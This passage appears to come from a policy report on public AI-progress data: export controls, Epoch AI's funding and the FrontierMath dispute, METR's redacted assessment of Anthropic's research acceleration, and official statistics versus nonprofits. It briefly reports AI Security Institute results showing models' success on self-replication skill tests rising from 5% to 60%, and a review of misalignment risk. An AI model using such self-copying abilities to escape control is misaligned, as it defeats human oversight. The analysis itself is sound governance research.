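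The controls would have less practical effect than the list suggests. Chinese companies could still offer restricted models to foreign customers over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source releases could receive automatic licences. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI systems that write malicious software on their own.

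The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November, but companies' duty to register before exporting a listed technology applied from the day the draft was published. Registering is a lighter requirement than getting a licence. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange a week later that it had registered some of its models for open-source release and licensing abroad. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek had registered as well.

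The ranking test would catch a model that was unusually good for its compute, which a threshold based only on training operations would miss. But like other moving thresholds, it could exempt a model that was no safer than before. A Chinese model ranked tenth would stop meeting the condition as soon as an American company released a better one.

The result would also depend on how a ranking counted models. If it listed three versions of each American model separately, a Chinese model could be outside the top ten while its developer was fourth in the world. A developer that wanted to export freely could avoid testing or submit a weaker version, though this wouldn't work once outsiders could download the model and test it themselves. Several of the best-known rankings come from American organisations, whose choice of tests could help determine what a Chinese company may export. The note that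 Token Runner quotes doesn't specify which evaluations count or what happens when their results differ, so a developer near tenth place couldn't be sure whether it needed a licence.

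## Who uses public data, and what the laboratories disclose without it

Officials, lawmakers and journalists often cite public AI data, but it is hard to find a decision that would have been different without it. The laboratories hold the most revealing data on the pace of AI and choose how much of it to release.

### Citations, briefings and testimonials

Much of the evidence that people use this data comes from its publisher, Epoch AI. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) counted 107 notable mentions in the media and reports, twice as many as in 2024. The four examples it lists are a Federal Reserve note, a Financial Times article, an International Energy Agency report and *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters. The count therefore mixes official documents with journalism and speculation.

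Epoch's staff also briefed members of Congress at an Aspen Institute conference, congressional aides, and the UK government's AI directorate. The UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office paid Epoch for consultations. Payment is better evidence of use than a mention, since an agency that buys advice probably intends to use it, but payment doesn't show what the agency did with the advice.

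Epoch asked its readers how its work had helped them and published ten replies, none from anyone who listed a government job. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, wrote that a report on Germany's AI compute strategy relied heavily on Epoch's cluster database to compare Germany with other countries. He said the report informed conversations with senior German policymakers, but he didn't name a decision that followed.

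The clearest claims that Epoch's work informed decisions came from outside government. Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving wrote that it often uses Epoch's figures in the forecasts behind its AI grants. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wrote that the company uses the method behind Epoch's capability index to understand its unreleased models, and that this supports many of its decisions. Google DeepMind had commissioned the paper that introduced the method. Satisfied readers are also more likely to answer a survey like Epoch's, and Epoch chose which answers to print.

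Anyone can check two other uses without relying on Epoch's word. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a staff note from February 2026, adds up the capacity of the clusters in Epoch's database. TIME magazine charted Epoch's data in its coverage of Biden's 2023 executive order. Neither use shows that the data changed a decision, since the note sets no policy and the chart explained an order Biden had already signed.

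A hearing or bill that depended on an outside estimate would be stronger evidence, but clear examples are scarce. When Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in 2025 how many AI chips Huawei could make, he used the Commerce Department's own figure. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony to the Senate in September 2026, but METR lists the testimony's subject as incidents involving AI agents, not trends. The Joint Research Centre's study of compute thresholds is probably the best example of an official report built on public data, but the European Commission has not adopted the study's main recommendation.

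### Figures that are easy to misread

The Federal Reserve's chart shows American clusters at about 1,400 quintillion operations a second in July 2025 and Chinese ones at 359 quintillion, a ratio of about four to one. The notes describe the Chinese figures as lower bounds, but the American figures are lower bounds too, because the database misses most of the world's capacity. The Chinese undercount therefore doesn't establish that the true American lead is smaller, and the sevenfold lead in Epoch's import data suggests that it may be larger.

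The same note shows how trade records can mislead. It compares American records of imports from Taiwan with Taiwanese records of exports to the United States, under three customs codes that cover servers, AI chips and related parts. In June 2025, Taiwan recorded about ten times as much trade as the United States did under one code, but less under the other two. The totals for all three codes differed by only about 10%, so the two countries were probably classifying the same goods differently.

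Someone who looked at only one code could have mistaken this for large-scale smuggling. The sixfold gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, unless it persists when related codes are included.

The Associated Press mistakenly described Biden's 10^26 threshold as a speed. Such mistakes by news agencies can spread especially widely because other outlets reprint their stories.

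### Three laboratories, three measures

In autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported how much AI was helping their own research.

Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

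Google DeepMind checked whether its models' scores on an internal capability index were rising faster than before, and found no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

These figures can't show which company benefits most from AI. OpenAI's success rate, for example, depends on which tasks its researchers delegate. Suppose two laboratories have identical agents, and each laboratory's agents complete 80 of 100 easy tasks. If one laboratory also delegates 100 hard tasks and its agents complete 20, its success rate falls from 80% to 50%, even though it has got more work done.

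Measures of code have a different weakness, because faster coding speeds up only part of a researcher's job. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. If coding once took a third of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the whole job would go only 1.4 times as fast. For the job to go more than twice as fast, coding must have taken more than 57% of the time. Thomas Kwa, in a note on METR's website, argued that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold figure implies that AI more than doubles individual researchers' productivity. Another note that month, by METR (2026), cautioned that the amount of code is difficult to translate into research productivity.

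Surveying staff isn't much better. That second note describes a survey in which four of 18 respondents thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, the true share could have been anywhere from about 6% to 48%. In May, METR (2026) had criticised another Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

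### Recalculating OpenAI's progress

Outsiders can do more when a company publishes measurements along with its conclusions. In November 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

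A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity, a related measure, is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity therefore went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year. At the newer rate, OpenAI would make three years of its earlier progress in about five months.

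The change looks large, but its cause is uncertain, and the second line covers less than ten months. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) pointed out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was widely believed to have struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may therefore have been catching up, with little help from AI. If so, loss should decline more slowly again once OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements. Another year of published data would help test this.

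A sevenfold change in loss also doesn't mean that models are gaining abilities seven times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Capability indices don't show the sharp break in the loss data. METR researchers have hypothesized that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

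Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who acknowledged that publishing the data gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. He thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, soon released his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that laboratories rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind". One company's openness may therefore encourage another's, although a single exchange is weak evidence. Disclosing progress is also much easier than slowing it. Comparing companies by loss would require them to test their models on the same text, but OpenAI's test uses private code, which its rivals presumably don't have.

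### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR had much more data for its study of Anthropic than for its study of OpenAI's loss, but could publish less of it. Its staff spent more than 11 weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, staffing, AI use and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

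METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The public part of its case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

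METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If the overall rate had exactly doubled, then without that help Anthropic would still have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The Associated Press reported only some of this uncertainty. Its story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), opened by stating that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It mentioned further down that the finding might apply only to well-specified tasks, but omitted the range from 1.3 to 3.

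Public data also suggests another explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's progress didn't accelerate until late 2025. Both companies may therefore have had the same one-off boost from reinforcement learning, with Anthropic getting it later. METR accepted that factors other than AI's help had probably contributed to the late-2025 acceleration. It also had access to internal data on reinforcement learning that might help settle the question, but outsiders can't check that data.

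METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

That reason is serious because training methods are among the most dangerous things to reveal in a race, and rivals could learn what to copy even from an estimate of how much a method helped. Anthropic also let METR disclose the redactions and describe what they covered. Two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had criticized the company and was published without any redactions, although Anthropic had the right to veto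 the whole review.

The fear of helping rivals is a less persuasive reason for withholding some kinds of evidence. A forecast of how fast Anthropic's models will improve might make a rival hurry, but wouldn't teach it how to match them. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell which redactions protected the world from a faster race and which protected the company's business. Nor does the fear of helping rivals obviously explain why Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

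The missing evidence matters for forecasts. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Whether the acceleration compounds depends heavily on bottlenecks, such as limits on compute or data. METR said it found none holding Anthropic back, but readers can't examine the details behind that judgment.

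The private data revealed something outsiders could not have found on their own. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that it had exceeded a factor of 2 overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

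METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

### Reporting in confidence or in public

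A regulator with legal powers could get such evidence without relying on companies to volunteer it. Confidential reports can cover models still in training, which public benchmarks miss, and the regulator can punish a company for lying in its reports. The regulator can also require every company to answer the same question, which would solve the problem with the three measures of research speed-up.

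Competing companies have trusted one outside body with information they wouldn't give each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models and nonpublic information for a joint assessment of catastrophic risk, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Companies might report even more to a regulator with a legal duty to protect their secrets, but a government database of those secrets would be an attractive target for spies.

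Outsiders can't tell whether a regulator has understood or acted on confidential evidence. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the Trump administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Secrecy makes sense for test results that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, but it is harder to justify for the general rules, such as which models the government tests and what results would lead it to ask for a delay.

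Public data lets anyone look for mistakes. Within days of METR's two analyses, pseudonymous critics used public information to propose plausible alternative explanations. Such scrutiny matters most where experts don't yet agree on how to measure something. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, safety standards can't rest on opaque judgment. A regulator can count a company's chips in private without losing much, since the method is well understood, but estimates of how much AI is accelerating research need more open debate.

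Public data is also less vulnerable to a change of government. The duty to report large training runs under Biden's executive order ended when Donald Trump revoked the order, while Epoch kept updating its database. Confidential reports to the US government also can't reassure Chinese officials, who don't see them and would have little reason to trust an American summary. If two governments want common knowledge of each other's compute, they need figures that both can see and check.

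Some evidence could go to lawmakers without becoming public. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and related evidence. Less intrusively, a regulator could compare each company's public statements with its confidential reports and publish any important differences. METR's review of the August risk report shows this can work, since readers learned that the public version understated the acceleration without learning how Anthropic had achieved it.

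## Official statistical agencies and philanthropically funded nonprofits compared

Statistical agencies collect answers in confidence and publish totals that anyone can use. Most widely quoted figures on AI trends, however, come from small nonprofits funded mainly by donations.

The usual standard for official figures is the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, ten rules that the UN Statistical Commission adopted in 1994. Under these rules, agencies should make their figures available to everyone impartially, explain their sources and methods, and use individual answers only for statistics. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) guidance *UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* explains that the second principle, on professional methods, also requires freedom from political influence and conflicts of interest.

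The UN wrote the principles for governments, but they are also a fair test of a nonprofit whose figures governments use. The table adds other qualities that matter for AI data, such as speed.

| Test | National statistical agency | Nonprofit such as Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel answers | Often, within its own country | None |
| Confidentiality | Required by law | Depends on promises and contracts |
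| Independence | Protected by law and custom, but politicians choose its head | Free of government control, but needs donors and clients |
| Speed | Regular releases, but slow to change its questions | Can publish a new measure within weeks |
| Stable definitions | Follows published standards | Can change them whenever it likes |
| Continuity | Series can run for decades | Lasts as long as donors and staff support it |
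| Reach across borders | Mostly its own territory | Anywhere that leaves public evidence |

### What official bodies measure

Statistical agencies mostly measure how many businesses use AI. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), the US Census Bureau surveys a sample of 1.2 million businesses in groups of 200,000, and about 20,000 answer each round. The Bureau can compel answers to some of its surveys, but its *Information for Respondents to Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* describes this one as voluntary.

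With 20,000 answers, the random sampling error is probably below one percentage point. The bigger concern is that 90% of businesses don't reply. If businesses that used AI were one and a half times as likely to respond as those that didn't, a result of 18% would mean the true share was about 13%.

In November 2025, the Bureau also changed its question from whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in any business function. Under the old wording, the share of businesses reporting AI use had grown by 68% in a year, to about 9.6% in September. The share was about 18% at the end of December under the new wording, so joining the two series would make AI use appear to have almost doubled in three months. Growth under the new wording has been much slower, and the share reached 19.8% by early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With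 at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Other surveys from late 2025 had very different results. The 32% figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, and the other figures are in Allen's note.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Businesses that use AI (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| The same survey, counting each business in proportion to its workforce | 32% |
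| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI, according to a survey of executives | 78% |

Allen thinks the main reason for the differences is that large companies, which use AI more, count for more in some surveys than in others. But the 32% and 78% figures are both weighted toward large employers, so weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the lowest and highest figures. Much of the rest may come from who answers the surveys and what they count as using AI. Allen suggests, for example, that executives may feel pressure to say their companies use AI.

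Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that the share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. These countries use harmonised surveys, so the gap between them is probably real. But the EU's 20% isn't directly comparable with the American 18%. Eurostat's figure covers businesses with at least ten employees, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), whereas about 57% of American firms have fewer than five.

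Official data on compute is much scarcer. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity. It then worked with Oxford researchers on a way to map the chips that large cloud companies offer to customers. *The geography of AI compute* reports that a 2023 pilot found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, and that only 13 OECD members hosted cloud chips suitable for training advanced models.

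The OECD now collects this information automatically, but it can record only which chips a location offers, because cloud companies don't publish quantities. A site with 100 H200s therefore counts the same as one with 100,000. The OECD's top tier includes both the A100 and the B200, which is about seven times as fast. The data also leaves out private clusters, where developers train many of the largest models.

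Official work on capability comes from a research body rather than a statistical agency. The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 frontier models since November 2023. It mainly shared its results with government and AI companies until it published a trends report, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. It also found that models' success rate on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

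The institute tests some models before release, which Epoch usually can't do, but developers decide what access it gets. Its report doesn't name the models or companies behind its results, and it withholds details of the most dangerous tests, so outsiders can't check the trends by repeating the work. Anonymity does have one advantage in a race, because readers can see how fast the field is moving without learning which companies are nearly tied.

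The report also borrows from nonprofits and companies. It uses METR's method for measuring task length, Epoch's compute estimates for closed models, and an index from Artificial Analysis. Open models were about four months behind closed ones on that index, and up to eight months behind on METR's tests.

### Why compute is hard to survey

Business surveys work because a total across millions of businesses reveals almost nothing about any one of them. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a total can reveal much more. Suppose three developers confidentially report training runs of 1, 3 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the agency publishes only the total, 10^27. The largest developer can subtract its own figure and learn that its rivals used a combined 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The size of the largest run matters most for setting a threshold, but the agency cannot publish it without disclosing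 one company's confidential data.

The Census Bureau is not allowed to publish a business's answers in a way that could identify the business. It could report the number of models in each tenfold range of compute, or wait several years before releasing totals, but there are so few developers that even a count might identify one. Epoch can publish an estimate for a named company because it works from public evidence and has no duty of confidentiality to that company.

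Under both the UN principles and American law, a statistical agency may use companies' answers only for statistics, so it couldn't tell a regulator that a company had crossed a compute threshold. This confidentiality encourages companies to answer honestly, but it makes official statistics unsuitable for catching individual violators.

A national agency's legal powers mostly stop at the border. American officials can question Nvidia about its sales, but they can't require Huawei to report its production or a Chinese company to list its smuggled chips. An agency could add up other countries' official figures if every country collected them the same way. Even then, assigning chips to countries would be complicated, because a Chinese developer may rent hardware in Malaysia that belongs to a company from a third country.

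Surveys also need definitions that stay the same for years, but expert advice on what counts as training compute changed within about a year. The U.S. Census Bureau invited comments on one revision of its business survey for 60 days starting in December 2024, and later for another 30 days. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the compute used in the largest training run grows by about half in 90 days.

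### How Epoch pays for its work

Epoch raised $10.3 million in 2025, spent $5 million and had 21 full-time staff. It carried out 13 commissioned projects and consultations. xAI and Google DeepMind paid it to evaluate their models' mathematical abilities, and OpenAI paid for harder mathematics problems. Other clients included British and EU government bodies and the investment firms Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater.

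Epoch AI lists about $50 million in donations with published amounts since 2022, about 96% of it from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In October 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million, more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025. That grant should protect Epoch from a sudden shortage of money, but much of its work could eventually end if this one foundation changed its mind.

Coefficient Giving also funds efforts to reduce the risks of advanced AI, so a sceptic might suspect Epoch of favouring figures that make progress look fast. Epoch says it takes no position on AI policy and that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch that all camps in Washington trust it highly, which is encouraging, although Epoch selected the comment for publication.

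Two other practices would look odd at a statistical agency. Epoch invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks while publishing estimates that could affect their prices. It discloses the investments and says they would bring in more money in scenarios where its work matters most, but they are still a conflict of interest. Official agencies are also supposed to serve every user on equal terms, whereas Epoch offers clients answers from its experts within 24 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Work with our experts*. It normally publishes the data it collects for clients, but it also gives some of them private reports.

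### The FrontierMath dispute

The clearest test of Epoch's independence came from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that it announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 25.2%, up from a previous best of 2.0%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, complained that many people who had worked on the problems didn't know about the funding. The technology site The Decoder reported the post's claim that more than 60 mathematicians had not been told, even after OpenAI announced o3's score. Fortune called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" and urged readers to scrutinise OpenAI's next release.

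Epoch gave its account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was still finalising. For those, it would receive only the problems. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. Epoch asked for it before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

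Under the contract, Epoch could tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work. Epoch accepted that it should have done so more systematically.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but outsiders couldn't rule that out when the score appeared. Epoch was free to test any model and publish the results. By the UN's standard, its main failure was in transparency, because readers didn't know that a company with a stake in the results had paid for the test.

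Epoch promised to disclose industry funding and access to data to contributors and the public from the start of future projects. It now lists donations of $70,000 or more and most paid work worth at least $30,000. It also seeks full editorial control over anything it publishes with a partner. OpenAI also commissioned the next set of 50 FrontierMath problems, but Epoch held back 20 of them (40%), compared with 17% of the original 300.

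These changes make it easier for readers to judge Epoch's work, but Epoch still ranks models made by companies that pay it. A small organisation that criticised a client harshly could lose income.

### A dismissal and a discontinued dataset

Official statisticians face political pressure. On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that American hiring had slowed in July and had been much weaker in May and June than it first estimated. Donald Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data* (2025) reports that economists who had served under both parties defended her and the agency.

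Trump dismissed BLS commissioner McEntarfer and accused her of manipulating the agency's figures but gave no evidence, as Mutikani (2026) recalled in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*. Agencies routinely revise early estimates as more employers reply. A year after the dismissal, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the agency in 2015, as her successor. Choosing a career official may have calmed fears about political control, and there is no sign that the dismissal altered any published figure.

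The episode still matters for AI data, which publishers often have to revise. An official whose figures showed that China was catching up, or that AI was destroying jobs, would know that an unwelcome number could get them dismissed. Foreign governments also know this. Chinese officials already have reasons to doubt American figures on compute, and they would have another if the president could dismiss whoever produced them.

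A president can't fire Epoch AI's director, but nothing obliges Epoch to continue a data series. Epoch has marked its supercomputer dataset, which showed 15% of computing power in China, as deprecated and directs users to a newer database of AI data centers. Federal Reserve staff had built charts on the old dataset as recently as February 2026. Users can't check on the same basis whether China's share has risen since.

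Retiring the dataset was probably right, because it missed most of the world's capacity and the newer database draws on satellite images. But an agreement that relied on the old figures would have lost its standard of measurement. Statistical agencies also make changes that interrupt their data series, as the Census Bureau did when it reworded its question about AI, but they are more likely than nonprofits to have a legal duty and a regular budget to keep measuring the same subject.

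### Proposals for government monitoring

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should build their own capacity to track AI. Officials would choose what to measure and keep control of the core data, while universities, companies and nonprofits did some of the work. Whittlestone and Clark worried that outside projects might be short-lived. Amazon, for example, ran a contest for warehouse robots from 2015 to 2017 and then dropped it, apparently because the company was disappointed with the progress.

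In "Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development", Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark predicted that if governments didn't act, the private sector would probably fund measurement that served narrow commercial interests. Clark worked at Anthropic, one of the companies that governments would be measuring. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark partly fits their prediction, since OpenAI paid for it and then used it to promote its own model. But philanthropy has paid for most of Epoch's work, a possibility they overlooked.

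Under their proposal, governments would look only at what an ordinary customer could see and would estimate compute from research papers. That was more practical in 2021, when developers still published such details, than it is now.

*The Closing Window* (2026) goes further, proposing that governments require developers to report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and stockpiles of hardware, and protect employees who expose wrongdoing. These measures are meant to show governments when they need to restrain AI development, preferably before any system can automate AI research. The paper acknowledges that existing benchmarks often miss important capabilities, so officials could be badly informed even if companies comply fully.

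Mandatory reports would probably go to a regulator, which could act on them. The regulator could also publish summaries, such as national totals of AI chips, though it would have the same trouble protecting companies' secrets when only a few report. The EU already requires developers to notify it of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so it could start by publishing a yearly count of those models.

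Governments could also let outsiders invent measures and then take over the ones that prove useful. Facial recognition offers a small precedent. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades showed that several companies' systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The following year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and published about 1,200 pages of additional analysis. Gender Shades had itself built on a dataset and method from the institute.

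The US national accounts are a much larger precedent. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private nonprofit founded in 1920, produced early estimates of national income. In 1932, the Senate asked the Commerce Department for official figures. The department borrowed the economist Simon Kuznets from the nonprofit to lead the work, delivered the results in 1934, and has produced national accounts ever since. Kuznets later disagreed with the department about what the totals should include, particularly military spending. A nonprofit that hands over a measure may therefore lose control of how it is defined.

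National income statistics were in some ways easier to hand over to the government than statistics on AI compute would be. They covered millions of workers and businesses, and the government already held tax records and industrial censuses for many of them. The United States also didn't need another country to accept the results.

Chip stocks are the best candidate for a similar transfer, because the unit is fairly clear and governments can demand sales records that Epoch never sees. Capability measures are less suitable for now. METR and Epoch both revised theirs substantially in 2026, and an agency that had to consult for 90 days before each change would struggle to keep its tests difficult enough. The agency could instead pay nonprofits to develop new tests and guarantee funding to continue the old ones.

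If a government took over the data collection, rival countries might also find the data less useful. Beijing may distrust an American nonprofit, but it has more reason to distrust the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls. The OECD could combine many countries' figures, but China isn't a member. If a nonprofit kept publishing its own estimate alongside the official one, each government could compare the two, provided that the nonprofit didn't copy the official data.

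## The climate precedent: observational records, the IPCC and AI assessments

Climate change is the usual example of scientific evidence bringing rival governments to an agreement. It involves two kinds of scientific work, which people often conflate when they cite the example. Some scientists measure the atmosphere, oceans and ice. Others, working through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), assess what the published research shows. AI now has two assessment bodies that partly resemble the IPCC, but they have much weaker measurements to draw on.

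### Measuring the air

In March 1958, the American chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide at an observatory on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano far from large sources of pollution. His instrument measured how much infrared light the carbon dioxide in an air sample absorbed, and he compared each reading with reference gases of known composition. The first readings were about 313 parts per million, and the average for 2024 was about 425.

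The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has run its own instruments at the site since 1974. The two records usually agree to within a few tenths of a part per million, or less than 0.1%. Stations from Alaska to the South Pole show the same rise. A government that distrusts American figures can build its own station, as China did on Mount Waliguan in the 1990s, and it will find the same trend.

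The record has come close to ending more than once. Budget cuts stopped the measurements for about three months in 1964, and in 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the NOAA laboratory that runs the agency's measurements there. The wider observing system is harder to shut down because many governments pay for it. National weather services fund their own stations and exchange data through the World Meteorological Organization, and about 30 countries maintain some 4,000 floats that measure ocean temperature.

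Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so the Mauna Loa record can't show which country emitted it. Governments calculate their own emissions, mostly from fuel statistics, and these figures are less reliable than the Mauna Loa record. In 2012, Dabo Guan and colleagues found that Chinese provinces' figures for 2010 implied 1.4 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than the national figures did, a gap roughly equal to Japan's annual emissions. Even in climate policy, then, judging a single country depends partly on what it reports about itself.

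### How governments approve an assessment

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. The IPCC takes no measurements of its own. Governments fund it through voluntary contributions, usually less than 10 million Swiss francs a year, and the scientists who write its reports work unpaid. For its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 publications and addressed about 78,000 review comments.

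Governments agree on the outline, nominate experts and comment on drafts, but scientists write the chapters. Delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors attend to make sure that changes remain consistent with the chapters.

By the end of the meeting, each government has accepted every sentence in front of the others, which comes close to creating common knowledge. Publishing data alone can't achieve this. A government can still ignore the findings, but disputing them is awkward.

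The procedure can also remove useful information. In 2014, governments cut figures showing emissions by country income group from the summary of an IPCC report, because some delegates feared how others would use them in treaty negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report. Governments approving a similar summary on AI might well cut figures on each country's share of the world's compute.

The IPCC's review process does not catch every mistake. Its 2007 assessment included a false claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the IPCC tightened its procedures after an outside inquiry.

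The IPCC process is also slow. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized.

### From the first report to the Paris stocktake

In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC was certain that emissions would warm the planet but thought it would take a decade or more to detect the effect unequivocally. The UN General Assembly opened treaty negotiations that December. In the framework convention of 1992, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define "dangerous". Rich countries also accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

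The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding emissions targets that averaged about 5% below 1990 levels. The United States never ratified it, and China and India had no targets. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

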